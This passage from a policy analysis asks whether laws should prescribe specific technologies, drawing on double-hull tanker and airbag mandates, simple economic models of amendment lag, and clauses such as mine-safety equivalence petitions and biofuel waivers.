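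The double-hull mandate does not explain the first drop in spills. Less oil was spilled in US waters in 1991–95 than in earlier five-year periods, but the National Research Council pointed out in *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) that the first compulsory retirements of single-hull ships came only in 1995. The council credited better inspections and owners' fear of paying for spills, which the same Act had made more expensive. Liability lets owners choose how to avoid spills, so some of the Act's early success probably came from a provision that did not require a particular design.

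### What the United States lost by refusing the mid-deck

In March 1992 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its own double-hull rule and accepted the mid-deck as an alternative. The United States had proposed an international rule but reserved its position on the IMO's, partly because of the mid-deck, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Double Hull Standards for Vessels Carrying Oil in Bulk* (1995).

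The 1990 Act required the government to determine within six months whether any other design protected the sea as well as a double hull. In December 1992 the Coast Guard reported that it had found no design equal to the double hull in groundings, but also that the methods for comparing designs were immature. It recommended leaving the law unchanged. Ten public comments on its technical rules asked for alternatives, and twelve supported only double hulls. The Coast Guard replied to the ten that Congress would have to amend the Act first.

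The National Academies' *Environmental Performance of Tanker Designs in Collision and Grounding* (2001) gave two reasons why the Coast Guard would not consider designs that might be as effective as double hulls and cheaper: the wording of the Act and the difficulty of comparing complex ships. In 2004 Congress addressed the difficulty of comparison by ordering an index to score alternatives against double hulls. The Coast Guard published it in July 2005 (Federal Register, *Environmental Equivalency Evaluation Index*, 2005). In Marine Link's *Performance Assessment of Alternative Tanker Designs* (2005), a law firm welcomed the index as a step towards freeing designers from a "double-hull strait jacket". But Congress never changed the Act's wording, so a large tanker with a perfect score still could not enter US waters without a double hull.

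The financial loss from excluding rival designs was probably small. The National Research Council estimated in 1998 that replacing the world's single-hull fleet with double-hulled ships and running them for 20 years would cost about $30 billion more than using new single-hull ships. The difference was roughly 10 cents a barrel, or 0.5 to 1 percent of the delivered cost of oil. A rival design would have saved the full $30 billion only if it cost no more than a single hull.

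The loss of evidence may matter more. The IMO later approved an improved mid-deck ship, the Coulombi egg tanker, but the American refusal effectively stopped shipyards from building it, since owners had little reason to order a tanker that could not trade with the United States. So nobody can use accident records to measure how well the mid-deck limits spills, as Yip and colleagues did for the double hull.

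### Flaws in the first double hulls

The 1998 council report also found problems with ships that met every rule. Some builders had left out the lengthwise wall that normally divides the cargo space, so a single tank stretched from one side of the ship to the other. These ships would spill about twice as much on average as double-hulled ships with the wall. The committee tested nineteen double-hull designs and found that four, all with these wide tanks, could become unstable while loading or unloading. More than half of the double-hulled ships under 160,000 tonnes had this layout.

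The committee blamed design guidelines that engineers had written for single hulls. Congress did not need to pass a new statute to fix them, because it had mandated double hulls without setting any technical standards for them. The Coast Guard had set the width of the gap between the hulls by rule, and by 1997 the IMO had drafted a requirement that new ships be stable by design.

The Coast Guard had less freedom where the statute settled a detail. The statute defined oil to include vegetable oil, which international rules treated separately, and the agency concluded that it could not make an exception. Congress amended another definition quickly, exempting vessels that supply offshore rigs and some small fishing vessels in 1992 and refining the fishing exemption a year later. Narrow amendments can pass quickly when few people oppose them.

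By 2015 the industry had largely accepted the mandate. The American Waterways Operators, a trade group for barge and tugboat companies, said in WorkBoat's *AWO says single hull phaseout was a success* that the law had let owners plan billions of dollars of investment. Its members had already paid for the new vessels and had no reason to want cheaper single-hulled competitors back.

### Twenty years of reversals over airbags

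When a car with an airbag crashes, sensors detect the sudden slowing and set off a chemical that fills a fabric bag with gas. The bag inflates in about a twentieth of a second, then vents gas as the person sinks into it, which spreads the force over the head and chest.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety agency, first proposed requiring automatic crash protection in 1969. Few Americans wore seat belts, so the agency wanted equipment that worked without the driver doing anything. Carmakers could use airbags or automatic belts, which wrapped around the person. The agency adopted a requirement in 1970 and then postponed it. President Ford's transportation secretary dropped it in 1976, President Carter's restored it in 1977, and the Reagan administration rescinded it in 1981. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that NHTSA had not properly justified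 the rescission. By the court's count, the agency had issued about 60 rulemaking notices on the subject. In 1984 the Reagan administration ordered a phase-in but still let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic belts.

Congress ended the dispute in December 1991 by naming the device, which agency rules had failed to settle for two decades. The law required airbags for the driver and front passenger in all new cars from September 1997 and in light trucks a year later. Automatic belts no longer met the requirement. The law is grade 4 because a carmaker could get only a temporary exemption, and only if its supply of parts broke down.

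Carmakers already had experience with airbags. General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with them in the mid-1970s, and Chrysler began making driver airbags standard in 1988. Automatic belts annoyed many drivers, so few people missed that option when the law removed it.

### What the airbags did

NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives in the United States by the end of 2017, based on statistical comparisons of similar crashes in cars with and without airbags. In 1977 the government predicted that automatic protection would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, but the estimate for airbags in 2017 was under 3,000. Most people had started wearing seat belts by then, which left fewer deaths for airbags to prevent.

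NHTSA has also attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to frontal airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes. Most of the victims were passengers, and more than 90 percent of those were children and infants. Early passenger airbags did more harm than good for young children in the front seat. A bag can leave the dashboard at up to 200 miles an hour. Many of the children were not wearing belts and slid forward as the car braked, so the bag struck them while it was still inflating. Others were in rear-facing baby seats, which put their heads close to the dashboard.

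The bags were so powerful largely because of NHTSA's test. Cars had to protect an average-sized male dummy with no seat belt in a 30-mile-an-hour crash into a wall, and stopping the dummy in time required a fast, stiff bag. But the 1991 law did not specify this test, so in March 1997 NHTSA could allow carmakers to use a gentler one, which let them cut the force of inflation by roughly 20 to 35 percent. Later that year the agency allowed switches to turn off the bag for people at particular risk.

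In 1998 Congress told NHTSA to require advanced airbags that would protect people of different sizes while reducing the danger to children. NHTSA's 2000 rule added tests with dummies of a small woman, a six-year-old, a three-year-old and a baby, and applied to new vehicles in stages from 2003 to 2006. Carmakers could comply with either a sensor that turns the bag off when a child is in the seat or a bag that inflates gently enough not to injure the child. Nearly 90 percent of the deaths from low-speed inflation occurred in vehicles made before 1998. The newer bags explain part of this difference, but parents had also learned to put children in the back seat.

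A later scandal involved a different part of the airbag, the inflator. The Japanese supplier Takata used a propellant that could break down in heat and humidity and make the inflator's metal container explode, spraying fragments into the car. At least 28 people have died in the United States, and carmakers have had to recall about 67 million inflators. No law specified the propellant, so replacing it did not require Congress to act. But finding the problem took years, and Takata had given carmakers false test data.

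### Why these two laws lasted

Double hulls and airbags were both in use before Congress required them. Double-hulled tankers already carried chemicals and refined fuels, although they tended to be small, according to the National Research Council's *Effects of Double-Hull Requirements on Oil Spill Prevention* (1996). Thousands of drivers had used airbags. This experience showed that the basic designs worked, but it did not reveal every danger, since few children had sat in front of a passenger airbag before the 1990s. Utah, by contrast, gave digital signatures special legal status before anyone knew whether the public would buy certificates.

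The problems they addressed also changed slowly. Reefs do not adapt to thicker hulls the way smugglers can adapt to scanners, and tankers stay in service for decades. But computers exceeded the 1997 export threshold within a few years.

Both harms were also easy to count. When a child died in a minor crash, investigators could usually trace the death to the airbag, and NHTSA could see the pattern because it already kept a record of every fatal road crash. The data on oil spills were weaker. The council's 1998 committee complained that the quality of the Coast Guard's data varied from year to year.

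But good evidence did not quickly end the oxygen rule for petrol, probably because the harm came from the oxygen requirement, which was in the statute itself. Airbags, by contrast, killed children because of how hard they inflated, which NHTSA controlled by rule. If airbags had been dangerous at any force, drivers would have had to wait for Congress to act too.

These features do not guarantee success either. The 1977 scrubber rule also dealt with a slowly changing technology and left details to an agency, but low-sulphur coal was a cheaper alternative to scrubbers. Double hulls and airbags had no clearly better alternative, and a mandate can last a long time simply for that reason.

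### Why a list of cases cannot give the rate of failure

These two laws show that naming a design does not always make a law fail, but they are little evidence of how often it does. People remember mandates that went badly because those produce lawsuits, audits and angry articles, while mandates that work become an ordinary part of life. Few people discuss the 1893 law requiring railway cars to have couplers that lock on impact, or the 1956 law requiring refrigerators to have doors that open from the inside, though both requirements are still law.

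If Congress had passed 100 laws that named a design and 10 had failed, a writer looking for examples might find all 10 failures but only two famous successes. Ten of the 12 known cases would then be failures, although the true failure rate would be 10 percent. The features that double hulls and airbags share are also weak evidence of what makes such laws last, because this section includes both laws only because they lasted. Some forgotten failures may have had the same features.

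A fair sample would have to be chosen from the text of laws, before anyone looked at how they turned out. Researchers could list every federal statute from, say, 1960 to 2000 that required a particular device or method, pick some at random and grade each one. They would then follow each law for the same period, perhaps 25 years, using a definition of failure fixed in advance. That definition would have to cover laws that agencies quietly stopped enforcing, such as the container-scanning mandate, as well as those that Congress repealed.

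They would also need to record whether evidence, feasibility or acceptance had changed for each law. If 20 laws in a sample of 60 faced such a change, and 12 of those 20 then performed badly while none of the other 40 did, the failure rate would be 20 percent overall but 60 percent among the laws that faced a change. The second rate measures fragility.

Finally, the sample would need comparable laws that left the method open. Legislators are probably more willing to name a design when it already looks proven, as airbags did by 1991. If so, laws that name a design would tend to cover better-proven technologies, and simply comparing the two kinds of law would make naming a design look less risky than it is.

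## The argument for and against naming a method

Until someone carries out such a study, lawmakers deciding whether to name a method have to reason from how governments, firms and technologies tend to behave. The argument for naming one has four premises:

1. Later governments and agencies will want to back away from a goal when it becomes expensive, and a statute that names the means makes this harder.
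2. Inspectors can check a named method more easily than a result.
3. If a rule leaves the means open, firms will evade it or influence what counts as compliance.
4. Firms invest in meeting a goal only if they know what the law will require for years ahead.

Therefore, if the goal matters enough, the legislature should write the method into the statute.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that the method will keep working. Opponents mainly attack that assumption, but the premises have problems too.

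### Will later governments back down?

Kydland and Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government that chooses the best policy at each moment can end up with worse results than one that binds itself in advance. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. It can arise even when everyone agrees on the goal and the government knows exactly what its policies will do.

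One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. Once houses exist, though, it is worth building dams and levees to protect them. People know the government will do this, so they build houses there, and the government then pays for the dams and levees. A law against building there would have avoided both the danger and the expense.

The general version has two periods. The government sets policies π₁ and π₂, people make decisions x₁ and x₂, and *S* measures how well society does. People's first decision depends partly on the policy they expect later. By the second period x₁ has already happened, so a government that simply does its best sets π₂ so that

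∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

The two terms are the policy's direct effect and its effect through people's second decision. A government that could fix π₂ in advance would add a third term, for its effect through their first decision:

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

In the flood plain example, the third term represents the houses that people would not build if they knew no dams were coming. The later government leaves this term out, however far ahead it looks, because the houses are already there.

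A safety deadline can create the same problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency gives shipowners five years to fit a device that will prevent $20 million of damage. Fitting it during routine maintenance costs $10 million. If nobody has fitted it by the deadline, enforcing the rule would take ships out of service and cost $30 million, so the agency would do better to postpone the deadline. Owners who foresee this will wait. If the agency could not postpone, owners would fit the device on time, and society would gain $10 million.

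But the binding deadline is what helps in this example, and a deadline for achieving a result could bind owners just as well. Kydland and Prescott argued for rules in general, and as the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains, a rule can set different responses to different circumstances, as long as it does so in advance. A statute could therefore commit the government to replacing a method when specified evidence appears. Kydland and Prescott also set aside ignorance about what policies do, which is often the main difficulty with a new technology.

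Supporters of naming a method can reply that officials find it easier to weaken a requirement for a result than one for a device. Officials can rewrite the test for a result, as they did for Yucca Mountain, but a requirement for two hulls leaves them less to adjust. This reply is good only if the statute also limits postponement, and the container-scanning law did not.

### Is a named method easier to check?

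Montgomery and colleagues suggest that agencies may choose design standards partly because they are easier to monitor and enforce. This advantage is greatest when a rule aims to prevent something rare. If a rule allows a ship's safety valve to fail no more than once in 10,000 uses, an inspector would have to see about 30,000 uses without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the valve complies, but could check that the ship has the valve in a few minutes.

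Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, found that enthusiasm for performance standards rested largely on theory. He argued that they can work badly when regulators cannot define, measure or monitor the performance they want. He concluded that regulators should examine how each alternative would work in practice, not that they should avoid performance standards.

Seeing that a device is installed does not prove that it works, though. Volkswagen evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), Coglianese's summary of his own article, treats the case as an abuse of flexibility. But the cars had equipment for controlling nitrogen oxides, and software that recognized the official test reduced the controls on the road. An inspector who only had to confirm that the equipment was there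 would have passed the cars too.

The advantage is therefore greatest for equipment that nobody can switch off, such as hulls. Even then, inspectors can check the device instead of the result only while the evidence still shows that the device produces the result. If a strain of bacteria becomes resistant to chlorine, inspectors who check only the chlorine tanks will keep approving water systems that no longer protect people from it. A rule that is easy to enforce can thus delay the discovery that its method has failed, unless someone also keeps measuring results.

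### Who can bend the rule?

Firms can also meet a performance standard while defeating its purpose. American regulators once required medicine containers that children could not open, but the standard did not cover whether adults could open them easily. The first ones complied but were hard for adults to open too, and some frustrated adults left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. According to The Regulatory Review, it took years before regulators also required that adults be able to use the containers.

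Naming a method prevents this kind of evasion, but, as Montgomery and colleagues point out, it guarantees a market to whoever sells the chosen technology. The scrubber rule did much the same for high-sulphur coal.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the danger is greater in fast-moving industries, where lawmakers know less than the firms they regulate. Large firms can recommend their own internal practices as "best practices", knowing that competitors with different systems will struggle to comply. His main example is California's 2018 privacy law, which legislators rushed through to head off a ballot initiative, using some wording from lobbyists. Companies later tried to shape the agency's rules too. Dickinson acknowledges that the law still gave people more rights. He is also sceptical of most new technology regulation, so his argument counts against open-ended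 rules as well as named methods.

One could reply that a legislature names a method once and in public, while an industry can try to influence an agency's tests for years with little public attention. But statutes can also escape close scrutiny, as the closed-door nuclear waste deal of 1987 showed. The third premise is right about evasion but does not show that naming a method reduces industry influence.

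### Do investors need a named method?

Legal scholars also debate whether laws should be technology-neutral, regulating conduct whatever technology people use. In *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, Greenberg argues that more specific laws fit their subject better and give greater certainty. His example of a neutral law is American copyright law, which since 1976 has covered works in any medium "now known or later developed".

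*Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing* (Linford, 2016) sets out Greenberg's four objections to technology-neutral laws. Legislators cannot predict what it will cost to apply old rules to new inventions. Broad wording leaves it unclear in many cases whether the law applies. Judges reach different answers depending on how they compare the new technology with the old. For example, Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying its owners, but courts found different grounds for holding them liable. Finally, extending old rules to new businesses can protect established ones.

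Greenberg proposes that the law name categories of known technology and that an agency decide whether new technologies fit them. In most cases where a new technology did not fit, its developer would pay a set licence fee instead of facing a shutdown. Linford agrees with much of Greenberg's account of the problem but doubts this solution. Every category has unclear boundaries, so a law with many categories could produce more disputes, and copyright owners might have to wait for the agency's decision before they knew their rights.

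The law professor Paul Ohm made a similar case about surveillance in 2010. A law that names a technology becomes visibly outdated when the technology changes, so the legislature has to decide how to treat the replacement. A broad law can extend to powerful new tools without a vote. However, legislatures don't always address outdated laws. The drafters of the 1986 statute on access to electronic communications meant it to accommodate new technology, but Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026) describes parts of it as decades out of date.

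A rule that ignores differences between technologies can also become unworkable. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 required submarines, like surface warships, to make sure a merchant ship's passengers and crew were safe before sinking it. Submarines had no room to take these people aboard, and navies widely ignored the rule in the Second World War. Crootof and Ard write in *Structuring Techlaw* that the treaties still technically bind the states that joined them.

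However, Greenberg and Ohm mostly discuss what technologies a law should cover, a separate question from how people should comply. A law can apply specifically to oil tankers and still let shipbuilders choose how to prevent spills. Their arguments therefore support defining a law's subject precisely more than prescribing a safety method.

Some firms want the law to name a method. Montgomery and colleagues report that small firms in particular may prefer clear instructions to the expense of finding their own solution. Barge owners credited the double-hull law with letting them plan their investments. But a mandate can also mislead investors, as MTBE producers found when several states banned their additive. Firms also don't need a permanent guarantee. If a factory will pay for itself in twelve years, a promise to accept its product for twelve years is enough.

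### What a legislature gives up by deciding now

The case against naming a method starts from the expectation that evidence will improve. Statutes are hard to undo, so a legislature that names a method now may be unable to use what it learns later. Keeping the choice open therefore has a value of its own.

Economists worked out this idea for environmental decisions. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when development would be irreversible and the value of preserving the area was still uncertain. Claude Henry published a similar analysis that year. They showed that decision-makers who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind taking risks, because the average ignores their chance to change course after learning more.

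Suppose that a chlorine mandate produces 10 units of benefit in its first decade, and that chlorine has a 70 percent chance of working equally well in the second decade and a 30 percent chance of no longer working. If the law leaves the method open, water companies produce 8 units of benefit in the first decade while they try several methods, and in the second decade they can switch to chlorine if it has proved reliable.

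| Choice | First decade | Second decade if chlorine works (70%) | Second decade if it fails (30%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name chlorine permanently | 10 | 10 | 0 | 17 |
| Leave the method open but learn nothing | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Leave the method open and use what companies learn | 8 | 10 | 8 | 17.4 |

The third row shows that leaving the method open is slightly better than naming chlorine, because the chance to learn adds 1.4. A legislator who compared only the first two rows would name chlorine.

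If the legislature could drop chlorine as soon as it failed, naming it would be the best choice, with an expected total of 19.4. The disadvantage of naming it in this example therefore comes entirely from the difficulty of changing the law.

The argument has two limits. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, such as an oil spill or a fatal crash during the delay. And waiting brings new information only if somebody collects it. A mandate can produce more evidence about its chosen method than an open rule would, as the airbag law did, though it usually produces less about the alternatives, such as the mid-deck tanker.

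Crootof and Ard describe a compromise. When lawmakers don't yet understand a technology well, they can ban obviously harmful conduct in general terms, gather data and write a more specific rule later. The difficulty is making sure they eventually write it.

### What if nobody ever chooses?

When a law leaves the choice of method to an agency, that choice can stay open indefinitely. Dickinson describes how legal challenges and procedural demands have made rules so hard to issue that American agencies increasingly rely instead on guidance and informal enforcement, which are less transparent. After twenty years of reversals over airbags, Congress had good reason to doubt that another round of rulemaking would settle the matter.

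Crootof and Ard note that a broad law can also make a more specific one harder to pass, because lawmakers think the problem is already covered and don't want to reopen old compromises.

This is a serious objection to the case for waiting, which assumes that someone will eventually act on the evidence. But a legislature that cannot write a specific law later may also be unable to repeal one. Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor in Australia, argued in 2007 that no drafting technique can keep a law effective as technology changes, and that the institutions that update the law matter more. Whether to name a method therefore depends on how long the method will last and how quickly someone can replace it in the law.

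### A simple model of the choice

A small model can compare the two risks. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates from real laws.

Suppose a named method yields a benefit of 1 a year while it works. After *T* years, the method lifetime, evidence shows that it no longer does its job. The law goes on requiring it for another *D* years, the amendment lag, and each of those years brings a loss of *c*. Then the legislature names a new method and the cycle starts again. One cycle lasts *T* + *D* years and produces a total benefit of *T* − *cD*, so the yearly average is

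(*T* − *cD*) / (*T* + *D*).

A flexible rule yields *f* every year. This is less than 1 because some firms evade the rule, inspectors find it harder to check and companies spend money looking for solutions. Naming a method is better when its average is higher than *f*. Multiplying both sides by *T* + *D* gives *T* − *cD* > *fT* + *fD*, which rearranges to

*D* < *T*(1 − *f*) / (*f* + *c*).

If *f* is 0.7 and *c* is 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.3*T* / 1.2, or a quarter of *T*. For a method that lasts 50 years, naming it is therefore better if the legislature takes less than 12.5 years to replace it. With a lag of 5 years, the average is 47.5 / 55, or about 0.86, compared with 0.7 for the flexible rule. If the method lasts only 10 years and the lag is 20, the harm during the lag cancels the earlier benefit and the average is 0, while the flexible rule still yields 0.7.

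The next table shows the longest lag at which naming a method still breaks even, as a percentage of the method's lifetime.

| Yearly loss from an obsolete method (*c*) | Weak flexible rule (*f* = 0.5) | Fairly good flexible rule (*f* = 0.7) | Very good flexible rule (*f* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (useless but harmless) | 100% | 43% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 7% |
| 1 | 33% | 18% | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 11% | 3% |

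The permitted lag depends heavily on the quality of the flexible rule. At a loss of 0.5, raising *f* from 0.7 to 0.9 cuts the lag from 25 percent of the lifetime to 7 percent. Doubling the loss to 1 while *f* stays at 0.7 cuts it only to 18 percent. If regulators can measure results well, there is little reason to name a method, but if they can barely measure them, even a fairly slow legislature may do better by naming one.

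The oxygen rule for petrol had a lifetime of nine years and a lag of six. With a loss of 0.5 a year during the lag, its average would have been (9 − 3) / 15, or 0.4, so a flexible rule would have done worse only if *f* were below 0.4. The double-hull mandate has already lasted more than 35 years. If *f* were 0.7, the yearly loss were the same and better evidence overturned the mandate tomorrow, Congress could take almost nine years to change it and the mandate would still have done better than a flexible rule. Nobody has measured *f* or *c* for either law, but the large difference in lifetimes would matter under most plausible values.

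The model can also include the risk that nobody ever chooses a method. If an agency's reversals leave no rule in force for 20 of every 50 years, and a flexible rule yields 0.7 in the other 30, the rule's average falls to 0.42. A legislature that named a method lasting 50 years could take up to about 31 years to replace it and still do better than the flexible rule.

### What the model leaves out

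Legislators don't know the method's lifetime, *T*, when they vote. Over many cycles this doesn't change the formula much, because the average lifetime and average lag can replace *T* and *D*. But a legislature may name a method only once, and an average lifetime of 30 years doesn't help if the method it chose fails after five. In a young field such as AI safety, legislators would have to guess even the average.

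The model also assumes that a good replacement is ready when the lag ends. For a law like the one on Yucca Mountain, *D* should run until the replacement works, which can be years after the amendment.

It also treats harm as a steady yearly loss. If an obsolete method usually does little harm but occasionally allows a disaster, *c* could be small in most years and enormous in one. Counting only typical years would make naming a method look safer than it is.

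Naming a method brings benefits first and losses later, so anyone who gives more weight to earlier benefits will find it more attractive than the formula suggests. This preference could be sensible when people are dying now from a problem that a proven device can solve, but it can also tempt legislators to leave the losses to their successors.

The four variables also affect one another. Inspectors who check only for a device may take longer to notice that it has failed, which makes *T* look longer than the method's useful life. Companies that sell the device may lobby against changing the law, which increases *D*. Flexible rules also have delays, and *f* may fall as firms learn to evade them.

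Finally, the model treats *D* as a fixed feature of the legislature, but lawmakers can shorten it when they write the statute, for instance by giving an agency power over the method or adding an equivalence clause. The same method could then be a poor choice under one draft and a good one under another.

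## Clauses that let a law change its method

Some laws include clauses that set out how officials may replace, suspend or re-examine a required method. Several of these laws are old enough to show how well the clauses work and what drawbacks they have.

### Accepting an equivalent method

The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 has an equivalence clause. A US mine may replace a required safety measure with another that will "at all times guarantee no less than the same measure of protection", according to the Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Petition for Modification of Application of an Existing Mandatory Safety Standard* (2021). The clause covers standards that Congress wrote into the statute as well as those added later by the agency, which enforces the Act.

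The mine's operator or the miners' representative has to propose the alternative and supply the evidence. MSHA then publishes a notice, takes comments, sends investigators to the mine and decides. MSHA's *Supporting Statement for Petitions for Modification of Mandatory Safety Standards* (2025) reports an average of 46 petitions a year from 2021 to 2023. A mine needs about 40 hours to prepare one. For planning purposes, the agency assumes that it approves three quarters of petitions.

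The clause proved useful when 3M stopped making the Airstream, a powered respirator for coal miners. Powered respirators use a fan to blow filtered air over the face and keep out dust. A spark from the battery could ignite methane, so the rules allow only MSHA-approved electrical equipment in the most dangerous parts of a mine. The Airstream was approved, and many mines had used it for more than 40 years. According to MSHA's *Petition* (2021) on the Foidel Creek Mine in Colorado, 3M stopped making it on June 1, 2020, and had no other approved model. The makers of two possible substitutes were not seeking approval.

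The mine's owner had asked in November 2019 to use those two models. MSHA studied their safety certificates, which came from other testing bodies. It relied on a finding by government researchers that the international test was at least as protective as its own. Its investigators also checked underground that the respirators did not interfere with other equipment. In January 2021 it allowed both, on conditions such as switching them off when methane reached 1 percent.

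Three months later, MSHA's *Petition* (2021) on the Skyline Mine in Utah allowed the same two models and refused a third. The mine had described the third model as safe in explosive air, but the manufacturer made no such claim. MSHA had never evaluated it, and the mine had no unit on site to test.

The clause let mines keep protecting their workers without a new law, but the process was slow and each mine had to petition separately. Foidel Creek waited more than thirteen months, seven of them after 3M had stopped production. Skyline had to file its own petition for the same equipment. MSHA's *Petition Docket No. M-2025-036-C* (2025) shows that Skyline's owner petitioned again in March 2025 about respirators in a different part of the mine. That summer MSHA (2025) proposed letting every mine use such respirators without a petition if they met set specifications. The agency expected this to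 cut petitions from 46 a year to 20, according to PolicyRisk's *Underground Miners Could Use More Respirators Without Special Permission* (2025).

Officials can also misjudge what counts as equivalent. MSHA had let some mines ventilate their working areas with air that had passed along conveyor belts. In 2004 it issued a general rule allowing this, arguing that the rule's protections were at least equal to those in its earlier individual permissions. In January 2006 a conveyor-belt fire killed two miners in West Virginia, and Congress ordered an independent panel to re-examine the practice. After the panel reported in December 2007, Congress set deadlines for new rules, which MSHA then proposed.

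An equivalence clause also works only if regulators can measure equivalence. MSHA could compare respirators because engineers already had a test for sparks. When the Coast Guard first looked for a design equal to the double hull, it had no mature way to compare tankers, so even a generous clause might not have let it approve the mid-deck design.

### Waiving a target that nobody can meet

In 2007 Congress ordered fuel companies to use cellulosic biofuel, which comes from grass, wood and crop stalks rather than grain. The industry was just starting, but the law required 100 million gallons in 2010 and 16 billion by 2022. Congress also told the EPA to lower the requirement for any year when production was expected to fall short, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)*.

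Under the law, the EPA "shall reduce the applicable volume" to the amount it projects for the coming year. This cut was compulsory, and refiners did not have to prove any harm. California, by contrast, had to persuade the EPA to waive the oxygen rule for petrol, and failed twice.

The EPA had to use this power every year from 2010 to 2022, the whole period for which the law set volumes. The table gives some of the results in millions of gallons, adjusted for energy content.

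| Year | Volume in the 2007 law | Volume the EPA required | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 500 | 10.45, which a court threw out | 2% |
| 2013 | 1,000 | 6, later cut to about 0.8 | 0.1% |
| 2016 | 4,250 | 230 | 5% |
| 2019 | 8,500 | 418 | 5% |
| 2022 | 16,000 | 630 | 4% |

Even the growth after 2013 came mostly from the EPA's 2014 decision to count landfill gas as cellulosic biofuel. Landfill gas has supplied most of the total since. Liquid fuel from grass and wood, which Congress had hoped to encourage, remains scarce.

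The waiver shifted the dispute from the target to the forecast. For 2012 the EPA projected 8.65 million gallons of fuel (10.45 million after the energy adjustment), while the government's Energy Information Administration expected 6.9 million, according to Quimbee's case brief *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The oil industry sued, and in *American Petroleum Institute v. EPA* (2013) the D.C. Circuit threw out the projection because the EPA's method "did not take neutral aim at accuracy". The EPA had favored a high number to encourage the biofuel industry. The court pointed out that refiners could not make biofuel companies produce more, yet would have to pay if those companies failed to produce enough.

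Refiners bought credits from the government, at a 2012 price of 78 cents a gallon, according to the EPA. If nobody had produced any cellulosic fuel that year, credits for the 10.45 million gallons would have cost refiners about $8 million. The court upheld the EPA's refusal to lower the separate total for all advanced biofuels, so refiners had to fill much of the gap with other fuels, such as biodiesel. The law therefore also allowed limited substitution.

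The next year went no better. Soon after the EPA signed its rule for 2013, one of the two companies it was counting on announced that it would make much less fuel than it had reported. By the time the EPA reconsidered, the year had ended, so its revised projection was the amount that companies had produced.

Because the EPA could adjust the number, refiners kept asking it to. It rejected a petition from a refiners' trade group, American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM), about 2016, a year for which it had projected 230 million gallons (*Denial of AFPM Petition for Waiver of 2016 Cellulosic Biofuel Standard*, 2017). In December 2023 AFPM (2023) tried again, estimating that year's production at 759 million gallons, 81 million short of the requirement. EPA (2024) refused, noting that it could take into account unused credits that refiners had saved from earlier years. But EPA (2025)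 cut the 2024 requirement because production had again fallen short. It finalized the cut in July 2025, six months after 2024 ended.

The biofuel waiver prevented the worst result, fining companies billions of dollars for not buying a fuel that did not exist. But it also allowed Congress to leave its table of volumes untouched for fifteen years, although the table was wrong by more than 90 percent. Congress had foreseen part of this problem and included a "reset" provision, which required the EPA to rewrite the later volumes if it cut one deeply enough. The EPA triggered that provision with its rule for 2014 to 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2016), but did not use it until 2022, the last year in the table.

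### How far can an agency stretch its powers?

Delegated power can do more than a waiver because it lets an agency choose a new method, not only suspend the old one. How far the agency can go depends on how courts read the statute. From 1984, under the Chevron doctrine, federal judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The agency could later adopt a different reasonable reading, and so adapt an old statute without a vote in Congress.

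In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means and may no longer defer to an agency's reading just because the statute is ambiguous. The Court also said that a statute's meaning is "fixed at the time of enactment".

For example, rules against favouring some internet traffic over other traffic depend on whether a 1996 law classes broadband as a "telecommunications service" or an "information service". The Federal Communications Commission chose the first category in 2015, the second in 2018 and the first again in 2024. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that broadband is an information service, so the commission cannot go back to the other reading unless the Supreme Court disagrees or Congress changes the law. On the five-step scale, an ambiguous phrase that once worked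 like grade 2 now works more like grade 4.

Congress can still give an agency a choice by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate", as the Supreme Court recognized in *Loper Bright*. Judges then ask whether the agency stayed within its authority and gave good reasons. The federal overtime law, for example, exempts managers and professionals as those terms are "defined and delimited from time to time by regulations of the Secretary" of Labor. In September 2024 the Fifth Circuit relied on those words to uphold a minimum salary for the exemption, although the statute never mentions salary.

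Two months later a federal judge in Texas struck down a newer rule that had raised the minimum. He thought the new figure was so high that it replaced the statute's test, which is based on the kind of work people do. Even an express delegation has limits, and agencies may discover them only after working on a rule for several years.

A court may also block a very large change of method, even when the statute leaves the method to the agency in general terms. The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to base its limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". In 2015 the EPA read "system" to include replacing coal power with gas, wind and solar. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2022 because Congress had not clearly authorized the agency to make such an important decision.

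This makes drafting more important than it was before 2024. A clause such as "the agency may by rule replace this method with any other that better achieves the purpose" would probably survive a court challenge, while an agency's later reinterpretation of a vague term might not. The drawback is that the agency can also change the method back after the next election, as has happened with appliance rules.

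### Do scheduled reviews happen?

A statute can require officials to re-examine a rule at regular intervals. The Clean Air Act, for example, requires a review of the national limits on common air pollutants "at five-year intervals". In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) checked how often American agencies carry out such reviews.

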